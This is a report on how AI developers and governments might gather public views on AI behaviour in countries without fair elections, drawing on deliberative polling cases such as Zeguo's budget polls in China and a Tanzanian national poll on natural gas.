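# Eliciting public values for AI where elections are absent or untrustworthy

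## What elections do for a public consultation, and how public input reaches an AI model

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that regulate them, sometimes ask the public how AI systems should behave, for instance which requests a chatbot should refuse or how much an AI agent may do before checking with its user. A collective-input process is any organised way of gathering many people's views on these questions, such as an online vote on written statements, a ministry's call for comments, or a weekend of discussion among randomly chosen citizens. In a democracy, voters may eventually use elections to punish an organiser who rigs or ignores the process. About three quarters of the world's people live in countries where that is doubtful or impossible.

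In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked national samples in Germany and Turkey whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found almost the same level of worry in the two countries, with 29% of Germans and 26% of Turks mainly concerned. Germany has fair elections. Parties compete in Turkey too, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes the country as an autocracy because its elections and its freedoms of speech and association fall too far short of democratic standards. The report comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

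Germany and Turkey differ more in missing answers than in worry. The three German figures add up to 99% and the Turkish ones to 80%, so about one Turk in five gave no answer. Fear may be one reason, but it is probably not the main one. V-Dem counted both Turkey and Hungary as autocracies at the end of 2025, yet only about 2% of answers are missing in Hungary. Nigeria, which narrowly qualifies as a democracy, has as many missing as Turkey. Pew interviewed Turks and Nigerians face to face, and Germans and Hungarians by telephone. Only 19% of Turks had heard a lot about AI, compared with 51% of Germans, and people often skip questions about things they barely know.

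No decision depended on these answers, either, because Pew wanted to know what people thought and had no AI system to adjust afterwards. The organiser of a consultation has a decision to make and often prefers a particular result.

### Where a model's values come from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. How it responds to a delicate request depends largely on later training. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe the main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare possible answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model to score new answers, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. In constitutional AI, the developer writes a fairly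 short list of principles, and a language model applies them to produce the comparisons, replacing much of the workers' labour.

Laws and regulations can also shape a model's behavior by forbidding certain outputs or requiring certain safeguards, whatever the developer prefers. Klingefjord and his co-authors treat training and law as complements, arguing that models improve much faster than legislatures can act.

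The public can have a say at each of these points. A developer could recruit a cross-section of the population as its raters, but according to Klingefjord and colleagues, the ratings come from a small set of contractors who follow the instructions of an even smaller set of employees. They add that a wealthy outsider could bribe the raters, or sway them indirectly by changing the political climate. A state that controls the news can already sway them indirectly.

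Written principles suit a consultation better because ordinary people can read and argue about them. Collective Constitutional AI, the Global Dialogues and OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec all asked the public about such principles. Their weakness is generality. For example, Collective Constitutional AI produced the statement "The AI should be fun". A developer could derive almost any behaviour from a statement like this, so whoever turns it into training data makes most of the choices about how the model behaves.

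Legislators and ministries can hold hearings or publish draft rules for comment. The resulting rules apply to every company in the country, but the state runs the consultation, and in an authoritarian country the state's own accountability is in doubt.

The last point at which public input can reach a model is after training, when people test how the finished model behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organises public input on AI, runs Weval, a platform for testing models' cultural competence and moral reasoning. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its year, reports that these tests influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning during 2025. This is CIP's account of its own influence, and a developer can still release a model despite test results it dislikes.

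### What a fair election adds

Suppose a ministry surveys a random sample of citizens about facial recognition by the police, and most of them object. The survey is advisory, so the ministry may go ahead anyway. Where elections are fair, this is politically risky because an opposition party can quote the ministry's own figures in the next campaign. Officials can foresee this, which gives them a reason either to take the answer seriously or not to ask. Electoral accountability is both the public's power to vote decision-makers out and the effect of that prospect on what they do in the meantime.

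The threat of removal depends on other conditions. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, and elected officials who actually hold power. Parties must be able to form and compete, and speech, the media and civil society must be reasonably free. A consultation relies on all of these conditions. Rival parties have a motive to check whether the organiser drew a skewed sample or wrote a loaded question, and a free press can publish what they find. Participants need some assurance that they will not lose their jobs or go to prison for telling a room of strangers that the government's plan is dangerous.

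Without elections, people cannot vote rulers out, but weaker pressures can take the place of that power. A superior may dismiss a local official whose project causes unrest, and a ruler may prefer to learn about public anger from a survey before it leads to protests. But the superior decides what counts as failure, and the fear of unrest protects only groups that can cause it.

A university team that draws the sample and keeps the data can also partly substitute for electoral rivals by catching crude manipulation, and so can a competing ministry. But neither gains office by exposing it, and a team that needs official permission to return next year has a reason to keep quiet.

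A free press and legal protection for speakers can survive for a long time where people don't vote on who governs. Hong Kong under British rule had independent courts and outspoken newspapers, but its residents never elected the governor and so couldn't use a vote to defend either. Nord and colleagues now list Hong Kong among the places where government censorship has worsened most over the past decade, and among those where journalists increasingly censor themselves.

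The design of the exercise can provide some protection. Researchers worry about preference falsification, in which people state a view they do not hold because their true view seems risky. Anonymous answers reduce that risk if people believe they are anonymous. A list experiment goes further by estimating how many people hold a sensitive view without any individual revealing it. These techniques protect answers on a questionnaire but do little for someone who speaks up in a discussion group.

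The value of elections as a safeguard on consultations is easy to overrate. Voters choose between whole programmes, and hardly anyone switches parties because a ministry shelved a report on chatbots. Citizens also have little reason to study such a report, because one person's opinion is so unlikely to matter that learning the details is not worth the effort. The economist Anthony Downs coined the term "rational ignorance" for this. The case for elections as a safeguard therefore rests mostly on incentives, and on the opposition parties, reporters and courts that usually exist where elections are fair.

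Elections and the institutions that support them are weakening in many countries. Between 2015 and 2025, by V-Dem's measures, elections became less free and fair in 31 countries, and government censorship of the media worsened in 44. The range of people whom leaders consult before a decision narrowed in 37, including the United States. *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, also documents declines in press freedom, access to justice and the credibility of elections, in both strong and weak democracies.

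### How many people live without fair elections

In this report, an authoritarian regime is a state whose rulers cannot be removed by election. A hybrid regime holds contested elections on terms that heavily favour the incumbent. V-Dem uses a slightly different classification, with four types. The figures are for the end of 2025.

| Regime type in V-Dem | What distinguishes it | Countries | People | Examples |
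|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Fair elections, with courts and a legislature that constrain the executive | 31 | 0.6 billion (7%) | Germany, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | Fair multiparty elections and satisfactory freedom of speech and association | 56 | 1.6 billion (19%) | South Africa, United States |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | 3.8 billion (46%) | Hungary, Russia, Serbia, Tanzania, Turkey, Uganda |
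| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the executive | 35 | 2.3 billion (28%) | China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |

Closed autocracies are authoritarian regimes on any definition, but electoral autocracies vary. In some, the opposition could win an election under favorable conditions. In others, such as Russia, voting has become a formality, so they count as authoritarian regimes even though they hold elections. The 3.8 billion is therefore an upper limit on the number of people living under hybrid regimes.

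Other counts are lower. The EIU, the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher, puts 39.2% of the world's population under authoritarian regimes and 15.7% under hybrid ones, or about 55% together, compared with V-Dem's 74%. These totals depend heavily on how large countries near a boundary are classified. India, which V-Dem lists as an electoral autocracy, has more than a sixth of the world's population. Allowing for error in its own scores, V-Dem puts the number of autocracies between 84 and 105, with 92 as the best estimate. On either count, a developer that wants to hear from the world's public will hear largely from people who cannot vote their government out in a fair election.

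### Companies that nobody elects

The public does not elect the directors of an AI company. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 887 people to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab, reports that the participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey and considered nineteen proposals. V-Dem counts Nigeria and South Africa as democracies and the other three as autocracies, but citizens of all five countries lack the power to vote Meta's leaders out.

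Unlike Saudis, South Africans elect a legislature that can regulate what Meta does in their country, and they can criticise both the company and the legislature in public. Neither group can vote in the United States, where Meta is based and where the law can reach furthest into its decisions. American users can, so a consultation by an American company has some electoral backing for them that it lacks for almost everyone else.

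Users can leave, investors can complain and reporters can embarrass a company wherever it cares about its reputation. These pressures give more influence to people who have money or attention to withhold. They are also weaker when companies act together. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, held that November with 503 people in India and the United States, included Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. A shared consultation saves effort and may set a common standard, but it also leaves dissatisfied users with fewer alternatives.

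### Legitimacy, capture and uptake

The word "legitimacy" has two senses. In the normative sense, a decision is legitimate if people ought to accept it, whatever they think of it. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people believe they ought to accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether normative legitimacy is possible without elections, but sociological legitimacy clearly is. Survey researchers can measure sociological legitimacy.

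High public trust in a government's ability to regulate AI is not proof that it rules fairly. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that, among 25 countries, trust was highest in India, where 89% had at least some confidence in their country's ability to regulate AI effectively, and lowest in Greece, at 22%. Yet V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy and Greece as a democracy. Confidence that a government can do a job also differs from belief in its right to do it, and in most of the countries supporters of the governing party were more trusting.

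The same caution applies when participants say they are satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues want a model's values to be legitimate, meaning that the people it affects recognise and endorse them. They tested their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using a chatbot to interview them about their values. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if the group had not judged their own value the wisest. This is good evidence of sociological legitimacy among the participants, but not among the many people in other countries who would use the same model.

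Capture means steering a consultation so that its result serves the organiser or an organised group instead of reporting what the public thinks. An outside group can do this by packing the meeting with its supporters. *Public Consultation through Deliberation in China*, written by the organisers of the first deliberative poll in China, points out that some groups are better organised than others, so an open meeting may look like mass participation while a few interests dominate it. The organiser can steer the result more easily, for example through the wording of the questions or the choice of experts. If nobody exposes the capture, people may well accept the result more readily, so a captured consultation can have high sociological legitimacy.

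Uptake, meaning what the organiser does with the result, does not depend on elections in any simple way. After that first Chinese poll, in the township of Zeguo in 2005, the local people's congress voted to fund the twelve projects that participants had ranked highest. The poll's organisers conclude that a government without party competition can still achieve political equality and deliberation to a high degree. Meta, which is based in a democracy, has reported less uptake from its 2024 discussions. It promises periodic updates on how its forums affect its decisions, but *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, a company summary last updated in March 2026, calls the findings a "helpful perspective" and names no product that Meta changed because of them.

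### How a deliberative poll works

The Zeguo poll and the Meta forum both used deliberative polling, which James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised in 1988. He was responding to a complaint that in ordinary surveys, people who have little reason to study an issue give opinions on it without having considered it, and sometimes choose almost at random. His method estimates what the public would think if it had time and good information.

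Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, describes the procedure. The organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite a random sample, usually of 130 to 450 people, to an event lasting one or two days. They pay participants, typically 75 to 200 dollars a day, so that poorer people can afford to come. Before the event, participants fill in a questionnaire and receive briefing material that experts have checked for balance. At the event, the organisers randomly assign them to small groups with trained moderators. Each group discusses the issue and agrees on questions, which a panel of experts and policymakers answers in front of everyone. At the end, participants fill in a second questionnaire, and the organisers compare the answers with the earlier ones.

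At the first such event, in Manchester in 1994, 301 people discussed crime. Almost half changed their positions, most of them towards a more moderate view. Across the polls that followed, answers to about two thirds of the opinion questions changed.

A change of mind is not necessarily an improvement. The political scientist Robert Shapiro objected that the method shows only what opinion looks like under tightly controlled conditions. The opinion researcher Everett Ladd suspected a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being studied. Organisers can partly address these objections with a control group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that the 2024 Meta forum had a control group of 1,033 people, who answered both surveys without any discussion. If the control group's views stay the same while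 the participants' views change, events in the news did not cause the change. But the comparison cannot show whether participants learned something or wanted to make a good impression, because the control group had nobody to impress. That wish does little harm when the audience is a television crew, but Ladd's objection becomes much more serious when the audience includes officials who can punish participants.

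Whoever carries out each step can also bias it. Random selection keeps organised groups from filling the room with their supporters, which is its main advantage over an open meeting. But it does not stop an organiser from writing one-sided briefing material or inviting only sympathetic experts.

### Five questions to put to any consultation

The same test can be put to a village budget meeting, a national questionnaire and a company's forum on AI agents.

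1. Who sets the agenda? An organiser can often get the desired answer by choosing what to ask. One of the two guiding questions in Meta's 2024 forum was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" for users. Participants could reject particular proposals, but the question takes for granted that such experiences are wanted.

2. Who takes part? Volunteers tend to be people with time, strong views or an organisation behind them. A random sample corrects for this only as far as those invited accept, and as far as the list from which the organisers draw it covers the poor, the rural and the politically unwelcome.

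3. Can they speak freely? If they cannot, a perfect sample will faithfully reproduce what people think it safe to say. Numbers alone rarely settle the matter. In a 2019 poll of 142 countries, 9.4% of respondents in China expected AI to "mostly harm" their country over the next twenty years, the lowest share anywhere, against 47.7% in the United States, according to Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot*. Caution in front of an interviewer might explain some of that gap. But in Pew's 2025 survey the least worried public was that of South Korea, a liberal democracy, at 16%, so sincere optimism is just as plausible.

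4. What does the organiser do with the result? Here it helps to know what the organiser promised in advance. A company that commits itself beforehand to adopt any proposal with two-thirds support has given up some control. One that promises only to listen can select the findings that suit its plans and truthfully describe them as the voice of the public.

5. Who can challenge it? Someone outside the organiser's control has to be able to dispute the briefing material before the event, and the reported result and the response to it afterwards. In a democracy an opposition party or a newspaper may do this unprompted. Elsewhere, publishing the questionnaires, the briefing material and the anonymised answers at least allows researchers abroad to recheck the figures, though they will not be able to tell whether a participant held back.

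## Local budget deliberations and price hearings in China

China's 1997 price law requires public hearings on the price of public goods such as water and electricity. Officials have also held hearings on park entry fees, the relocation of farmers and a possible move of the Beijing zoo. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) reports that the head of the price bureau in Qinhuangdao said price hearings often end in an increase because business interests usually dominate them. In April 2005 the township of Zeguo tried to avoid that problem by inviting a random sample to its first deliberative poll.

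### Why Zeguo's leaders wanted a poll

Zeguo is a township, the lowest level of government in China, in Wenling, a city in the coastal province of Zhejiang. In 2005 Zeguo had about 120,000 registered residents and as many migrants, many of them drawn by factories making shoes, water pumps and air compressors. Wenling was already holding public consultations by then. Villagers found the Party's propaganda sessions dull, so in 1999 officials in the township of Songmen took questions instead. The political scientist Emilie Frenkiel writes in *Participatory budgeting and political representation in China* (2020) that residents asked 110 questions and got answers to 84 on the spot. Hundreds of similar meetings followed, but anyone could attend, and it was unclear whom the speakers represented.

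Early in 2005, Zeguo's officials had a list of thirty building projects that would cost 137 million yuan, but only about 40 million yuan (5 million dollars) to spend. According to Chen (2020), in *Wenling City Deliberative Poll*, they wanted to reduce conflicts of interest and the suspicion of corruption at a time when unrest was growing in China. Frenkiel notes that most of Zeguo's tax revenue goes to Wenling, but the township keeps its income from land and can spend it much as it likes. That freedom makes residents suspicious, so officials are safer if they spend the money through a public procedure.

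Jiang Zhaohua, the township's Party secretary and its most powerful official, had attended an international conference on deliberative democracy in 2004. Baogang He, a political scientist at Deakin University in Australia, helped him adapt James Fishkin's method. Jiang promised in advance to fund the projects that the sample rated highest after the discussion. The promise had no legal force. The China scholar Joseph Fewsmith points out in *Exercising the Power of the Purse?* (2006) that Wenling's consultative meetings had no place in China's constitutional order. The township's legislature, the local people's congress, still had to approve the list.

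### The sample, the briefing and the day

The organisers selected 275people from the household register in what local people called the ping-pong ball draw. Villages with 1,000 or more inhabitants received four places each and smaller villages received two, according to He and Lang in *The Enhancement of Deliberative Democracy in Local China*. Someone in a very large village therefore had a smaller chance of selection than someone in a village of 1,000. The draw selected households, and each household decided whom to send, so two thirds of the final participants were men. Migrant workers, who made up half the people living in Zeguo, could not be selected.

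Turnout was very high. Of the 275 people in the sample, 269 filled in the first questionnaire in March, 257 came to the event on 9 April and 235 completed the second questionnaire. Participants received 50 yuan each (about 6 dollars). Fishkin and his co-authors, who include He, think the legacy of authoritarian rule helped turnout, because people expected to take part when the authorities asked. Such high turnout leaves little room for non-response bias, but some people may have felt that they could not refuse.

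A committee of four officials appointed experts to study the projects and draft the briefing material. Fishkin and He helped revise it to include arguments for and against each project. The day followed the usual pattern of a deliberative poll, with sixteen groups of about sixteen people. The moderators were local high-school teachers trained to keep their opinions to themselves. Officials could watch but not join in. At the end of the day, participants again rated each project confidentially, from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important).

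### How the ratings moved

The average ratings of about twelve of the thirty projects changed by more than chance would easily explain. The table shows the four largest rises, the four largest falls and, for comparison, the Citizen Park, whose small gain could be due to chance.

| Project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage treatment, early stage, whole township | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Wenchang Main Avenue, a road crossing many villages | 8.3 | 9.2 |
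| Sewage treatment, Danyan | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Sewage treatment, Muyu | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Citizen Park, for recreation | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Rebuilding of Donghe Road | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Muchang Main Road, first stage | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Shuangchen Road, second stage, linking factories to main roads | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Wenchang Park, second stage, a showpiece square | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Fishkin and colleagues read this as a gain in public spirit. They scored each project from 1 to 5 by how much of the township it would benefit, and found a correlation of 0.66 between that score and the change in the project's rating. Participants' support had shifted toward projects that served the whole township rather than a few villages. Better-off participants did not draw the others toward their own views either. On eight of ten groups of projects, the average rating moved away from the initial position of the entrepreneurs and merchants.

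Officials were astonished. Jiang had not expected so much enthusiasm for sewage treatment, or so little for roads and projects meant to improve the township's image. Fewsmith's *Participatory Budgeting*, a later account of Wenling's reforms, reports that local officials afterwards admitted they had misjudged what people wanted and that their usual ways of finding out were badly flawed.

But a plain survey would have taught them most of this. By the published averages, ten of the top twelve projects after the discussion were already in the top twelve before it. The day of discussion moved two environmental and street-improvement projects into the top twelve and two roads out of it. It also made people much surer about sewage, which they had favoured from the start. The exercise did more to correct the officials' picture of public opinion than to change that opinion, and the correction came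 more from the random sample than from the deliberation.

The evidence that learning drove the shifts is also mixed. Participants answered four factual questions about Zeguo, such as how many parks it had, and the share of correct answers rose from 31% to 42%. Those who knew most at the end had turned most sharply against village roads, image projects and heritage projects. For sewage, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The study had no control group, so talk in the villages between March and April may account for some of the change.

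The spread of opinion within groups also narrowed in 71% of the cases that Fishkin and colleagues examined, a higher share than in most earlier deliberative polls. On sewage, it narrowed in all sixteen groups. The researchers attribute this to public spirit, but some of the narrowing occurred because ratings close to 10 have little room to differ, and some may reflect reluctance to disagree.

On 30 April the people's congress approved the twelve highest-rated projects by 84 votes to 7, with one abstention. Five years later the township had built all twelve and none of the lower-ranked projects.

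### From thirty projects to the whole budget

Zeguo held a second poll on building projects in March 2006. Participants again showed strong concern for the environment. Jiang appointed an official for environmental affairs and added about a million yuan in environmental funding. A nearby factory copied the method to discuss its working conditions.

The next step was much bolder. In February 2008 the township opened its entire budget of 248.5 million yuan, in 48 pages of detail, to 175 residents whom it had drawn from the voting registers. Sixty-three deputies to the people's congress watched, and nine days later the congress met to vote. It made four changes that He and Lang trace to the discussion:

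- Support for poor elderly people in the countryside rose from 20,000 to 100,000 yuan.
- Poor villages received 400,000 yuan for infrastructure, which came out of a programme meant to give every village a project.
- Spending on small irrigation works doubled to 1 million yuan, at the expense of a new civic square.
- The budget for Wenchang Pavilion, a heritage building, fell from 2 million yuan to 1 million.

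The four changes together involve just under 2 million yuan, or 0.8% of the budget. The elderly poor gained substantially from the fivefold increase. But although residents could now examine the full budget, they had less control over spending than in 2005, when the sample had in effect allocated the whole 40 million yuan. Opening the budget did make the congress more assertive. According to Fewsmith, it passed the budget by only six votes, a rare result in a body that normally approves whatever it receives.

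Zeguo stopped following the strict rules of deliberative polling after 2009. Frenkiel, who did fieldwork in Wenling in 2013, 2014 and 2020, reports that migrant workers had gained a group of their own, which is very unusual in China, and that organisers asked participants to visit at least ten families and collect their views. But organisers also drew 100 people from a separate pool of village officials, entrepreneurs, accountants, lawyers and head teachers, alongside 200 ordinary residents, to raise the "quality" of the discussion. Anyone they drew one year returned the next, on the theory that experience makes people more competent. The people's congress rejected the results three times.

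The elite pool matters most for measuring public opinion. With a third of the seats reserved for local notables, the average answer no longer estimates opinion in Zeguo unless the organisers report the two pools separately. The organisers, not an outside group, changed the sample. They valued informed discussion over an accurate cross-section, and perhaps found it easier to deal with.

### How typical Zeguo was

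Zeguo's method hardly spread, even within Wenling. The city's other townships mostly copied Xinhe, which also opened its budget in 2005 but invited volunteers and relied on the deputies of its people's congress. Political debate was livelier at Xinhe's meetings. In February 2008 deputies from one district walked out when officials refused to put their request for school funds to a vote. Their return led to an open debate between deputies, which was the first in any Chinese people's congress according to one researcher there. But most of the deputies were village officials and businessmen. Chen Yimin, the propaganda official who had promoted both schemes, conceded that Zeguo's participants represented the population better, but he still preferred Xinhe's because he thought volunteers understood budgets and discussed them more rationally.

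By 2008 five of Wenling's eleven townships had adopted some version of participatory budgeting. The rest held back, apparently because their leaders disliked the constraint it imposed. Fewsmith found no imitators elsewhere in the surrounding prefecture. Leaders get publicity and credit with their superiors for pioneering a reform, but little of either for copying one. Cost is another obstacle. The 2005 poll cost between 80,000 and 100,000 yuan, more than some poor townships had available to spend in a year.

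Other parts of China have tried different designs on a far larger scale. Since 2009 the city of Chengdu has given its villages around 22 dollars per person each year, which elected village councils allocate. The scheme has reached 5 million villagers. Frenkiel notes that the residents' representatives take the final decision in Chengdu, whereas in Wenling the people's congress does. Chengdu's councillors are often former officials, Party members and clan leaders. More recently, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) described research on a Chinese participatory budgeting programme with more than 20 million residents. Participation in local spending is therefore fairly common in China, but it is uncommon for it to combine random selection with balanced briefing and a binding promise.

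*How democratic are Chinese grassroots deliberations?* (Tong and He, 2018) is the broadest attempt to assess the field. Tong and He gathered and checked scattered case studies, then coded 393 deliberations against a framework for judging whether a deliberation is democratic. They found strong evidence that the experiments were democratic, but the overall picture was mixed because of variations and shortcomings.

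The result applies only to deliberations that somebody wrote up. A meeting at which officials simply announced a decision is unlikely to become a case study. Tong and He cite, among other works, a volume of selected "typical cases" from the People's Publishing House, which publishes the Party's own documents, and a collection from a United Front institute in Zhejiang, part of the Party's apparatus for managing groups outside its ranks. Editors of such volumes have good reason to choose successes. If the 393 cases lean towards the best, the share of all Chinese deliberations that meet democratic standards must be lower than the share in the study, by an unknown amount.

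The price hearings are a less flattering comparison. *Deliberation, demobilization and limited empowerment*, Qin and He's 2018 survey study of participatory pricing, found that taking part gave citizens only limited power over prices and tended to demobilise them, drawing them away from protest and other pressure outside official channels. An organiser in Wenling described the same effect as a benefit. He told Yuan (2013), for the state magazine article *Talk of the Township*, that people who have voted on a decision "wouldn't argue with officials", whether or not they liked the outcome. This gives a local government a reason to hold hearings even if it intends to change nothing.

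Baogang He advised Zeguo's officials and co-wrote the evaluation of the poll, the 393-case study, the pricing survey and the main theory of the phenomenon. His work contains plenty of criticism, but the field relies heavily on one scholar who helped build what he assesses. Fewsmith and Frenkiel visited as outsiders, so their accounts are especially useful, and both are more reserved.

### Authoritarian deliberation and its two paths

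In *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, He and Warren (2017) distinguish democracy from deliberation, though the two usually occur together. Democracy, in their account, gives the people whom a decision affects the power to influence it through votes, rights and other means. Deliberation is communication in which people influence one another by giving reasons, without threats, payments, deceit or appeals to rank. A ruler can keep the power to decide and still let reasons influence how to use it. He and Warren call this combination authoritarian deliberation.

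They give practical reasons for its growth in China. Market reform made the country harder to govern by command, because it created complicated problems, businesses with their own money and citizens who expected more. Deliberation gives officials information that frightened subordinates would hide. It also gives business a forum, protects officials from charges of corruption and spreads the blame for painful choices. Above all, it absorbs dissent. The Party can let a few prominent critics emigrate and keep its members loyal with good posts, but it can do neither for hundreds of millions of ordinary people. Constant repression takes a lot of resources, so the Party lets people speak within limits.

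Zeguo fits this account closely. Jiang said that by giving up some of his power to decide, "we gain more power back", because residents accepted the choice and the township could carry it out more easily. A nearby town that gave land to chemical plants without asking anyone faced riots and blocked roads.

He and Warren think such a system could develop in two directions. In one, deliberation stabilises authoritarian rule. Officials keep deliberation local and away from any independent organisation, and it gives them legitimacy in each place until demand for larger change fades. In the other, deliberation leads towards democracy. Consultation persuades only those it includes, so officials have to include more people. People come to expect consultation and resent losing it, procedures become fixed rules, and officials resort to a vote when discussion leaves a conflict of interests unresolved.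 He and Warren know of no regime that has become democratic this way, and in 2017 they expected the stabilising path to prevail in the short term.

The record since 2012, when Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party, supports them on the short term. The Party tightened its control over dissidents and universities and banned discussion of liberal democracy, but its Central Committee also issued directives in 2013 and 2015 to expand what it calls consultative democracy. Local practice continued. In a legal database, He and Warren count 193 official documents on public hearings in 2001, 1,833 in 2010 (the highest of the years they list), and 1,476 in 2016. Some of the topics also became more serious. In 2005, when He suggested a citizens' forum on petitions, which are formal complaints to higher authorities, officials dismissed the idea as "too idealistic". A decade later, citizens'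 juries in several cities were examining such complaints.

Some of the mechanisms on the democratic path have also worked on a small scale. Xinhe's new Party secretary dropped the budget discussions in January 2007, and the congress passed the budget, apparently in a single day. Deputies who had grown used to being consulted complained, scholars and journalists joined them, the city's congress backed the reform, and in April the secretary gave in. Zeguo's congress has passed two sets of rules since 2013 to protect its procedure from later officials who might not support it.

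Local deliberation has not led to democracy at higher levels of government. No township leader has had to stand for election because of it, and China is still a closed autocracy. Frenkiel found that local officials presented participation as "orderly", a means of reducing contestation and keeping society stable. That purpose is clear, but it is less clear that deliberation caused any of the stability. Fewsmith heard that petitions from Wenling had almost ceased, and He and Warren credit citizens' juries with reducing them in a county in Jilin province, but they add that some researchers believe deliberation increases petitions. The research that HKUST describes measures attitudes and behaviour six months after people take part. This is a much better test of deliberation's effects than whether the regime survives, since it has many other ways to do so.

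### Zeguo under the five questions

Officials designed all thirty projects in 2005. Residents could rank them in any order, but could not add one, ask for a smaller programme or question the land sales that funded it. Authoritarian governments can give citizens more control over the agenda. In 2013, Yanjin County in Yunnan let randomly chosen citizens, together with elected representatives, propose new budget items and decide by majority.

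The first sample of participants was as representative as the household register allowed, but it included too many men, which later polls corrected. The migrants' group made participation more representative, but the elite pool later partly reversed that improvement.

**Can they speak freely?** The best sign that participants spoke freely in 2005 is that they marked down the showpiece projects their leaders had expected them to like. The safeguards weakened afterwards. In 2008 the deputies who came to observe were allowed to speak in the small groups. A photograph in Yuan's article, from January 2011, shows a government worker helping an illiterate participant complete the survey on Zeguo's budget. The worker probably meant well, but that participant's answers were not confidential.

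In 2005 Zeguo handled the result of its consultation better than most organisers do, because it made a specific promise in advance and kept it. The three later rejections show that the congress has not bound itself to do the same every year.

**Who can challenge it?** Residents had no court or opposition party to turn to if Jiang had broken his word. Pressure came from other parts of the state. Chen Yimin persuaded Wenling's authorities to count the annual budget discussions in the evaluation of local officials, which affects their pay and promotion, so superiors may penalize a Zeguo official who skips the consultation. Xinhe's deputies could overrule their Party secretary because the city supported them. Anyone can also recheck the ranking, because Fishkin and colleagues published the averages for all thirty projects.

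### Why officials could honour a result about sewage

Jiang kept his promise at little risk to himself. Every project on the list came from his own officials and had passed a feasibility study, so the township was able and willing to build whichever projects ranked highest. It had the money, and higher levels of government had no claim on it. Sewage treatment served the whole township and raised no ideological objections. Fishkin and colleagues also observe, with some irony, that a Party secretary with few rivals can deliver on a promise more easily than a mayor with a hostile council.

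Roads were harder because building one in one village meant not building one in another. Everyone agreed on what roads are for but disagreed about who should get one first. A budget can soften such disagreements by funding part of a project or postponing it for a year. Wenchang Pavilion was handled in a similar way, though more than convenience was at stake. One participant in 2008 spoke of a duty to preserve what the ancestors had handed down, and another wanted the money to go to the poor. Deputies were as divided as the residents, and the congress cut the sum in half.

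Many questions about AI cannot be settled by splitting a sum of money. A chatbot either helps a user write a complaint about a named official or refuses, and people will disagree about which it should do. The state also has an interest in the answer, whereas it had none in the order of Zeguo's sewage works. The poll is good evidence that an unelected government will carry out public preferences when it has no strong preference of its own, but not that the same government would do so when the public's answer would limit its power.

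Local deliberation in China can address contested values. In Huizhou, in the southern province of Guangdong, local authorities used a modified deliberative poll to settle the claims of "married-out" women, who had married outside their village and wanted an equal share of its wealth. The dispute concerned justice between the sexes and who belongs to a community, and it had clear losers. He and Warren count the poll as a success. But the dispute was among villagers, and the officials who convened them could accept either answer.

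## Deliberations run by outside researchers in Tanzania, Uganda and Serbia

In Zeguo, the official who convened the poll also controlled the money, so he could carry out the results himself. In Tanzania, Uganda and Serbia, all hybrid regimes, outside researchers convened the deliberations. They have no projects of their own to protect and can ask about matters the government would rather avoid. But they do not control public money or pass laws, so they affect policy only if someone in power chooses to act on their findings.

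### A nationwide experiment on Tanzania's natural gas

In 2010 Tanzania discovered gas off its southern coast that the International Monetary Fund later valued at about fifteen times the country's annual output. Poor countries that find oil or gas often become more corrupt and more authoritarian, which economists call the resource curse. One common remedy is to put the revenue beyond the reach of politicians and the voters they want to please. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, wanted to know whether voters would waste the money. With James Fishkin and REPOA, a Tanzanian think tank, it organised the first national deliberative poll in Africa. Mujobu Moyo, one of the organisers, told KCUR (2015), an American public radio station, that there were already tensions over how to spend the money, years before any was due.

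*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that began in February 2015, when interviewers questioned 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods and gave each a mobile phone for later interviews. In half of these places, the researchers randomly chose seven of every ten respondents to watch a half-hour video about Tanzania's natural gas and the arguments over its use. All 702 watched it. The researchers then randomly invited 401 of the 702 to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April, and 370 came. Participants discussed the options in 25 small groups and questioned experts. In May, interviewers telephoned the whole original sample and reached 1,857 people, or 93%.

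People in the other half of the places saw no video and served as the control group. The table shows how far the other two groups differed from the control group in May, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.27 would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 60th percentile.

| Measure | Video and event | Video only |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the gas instead of using it for cheap energy at home | +0.27 | −0.02 |
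| Saving the revenue instead of spending it | −0.04 | +0.01 |
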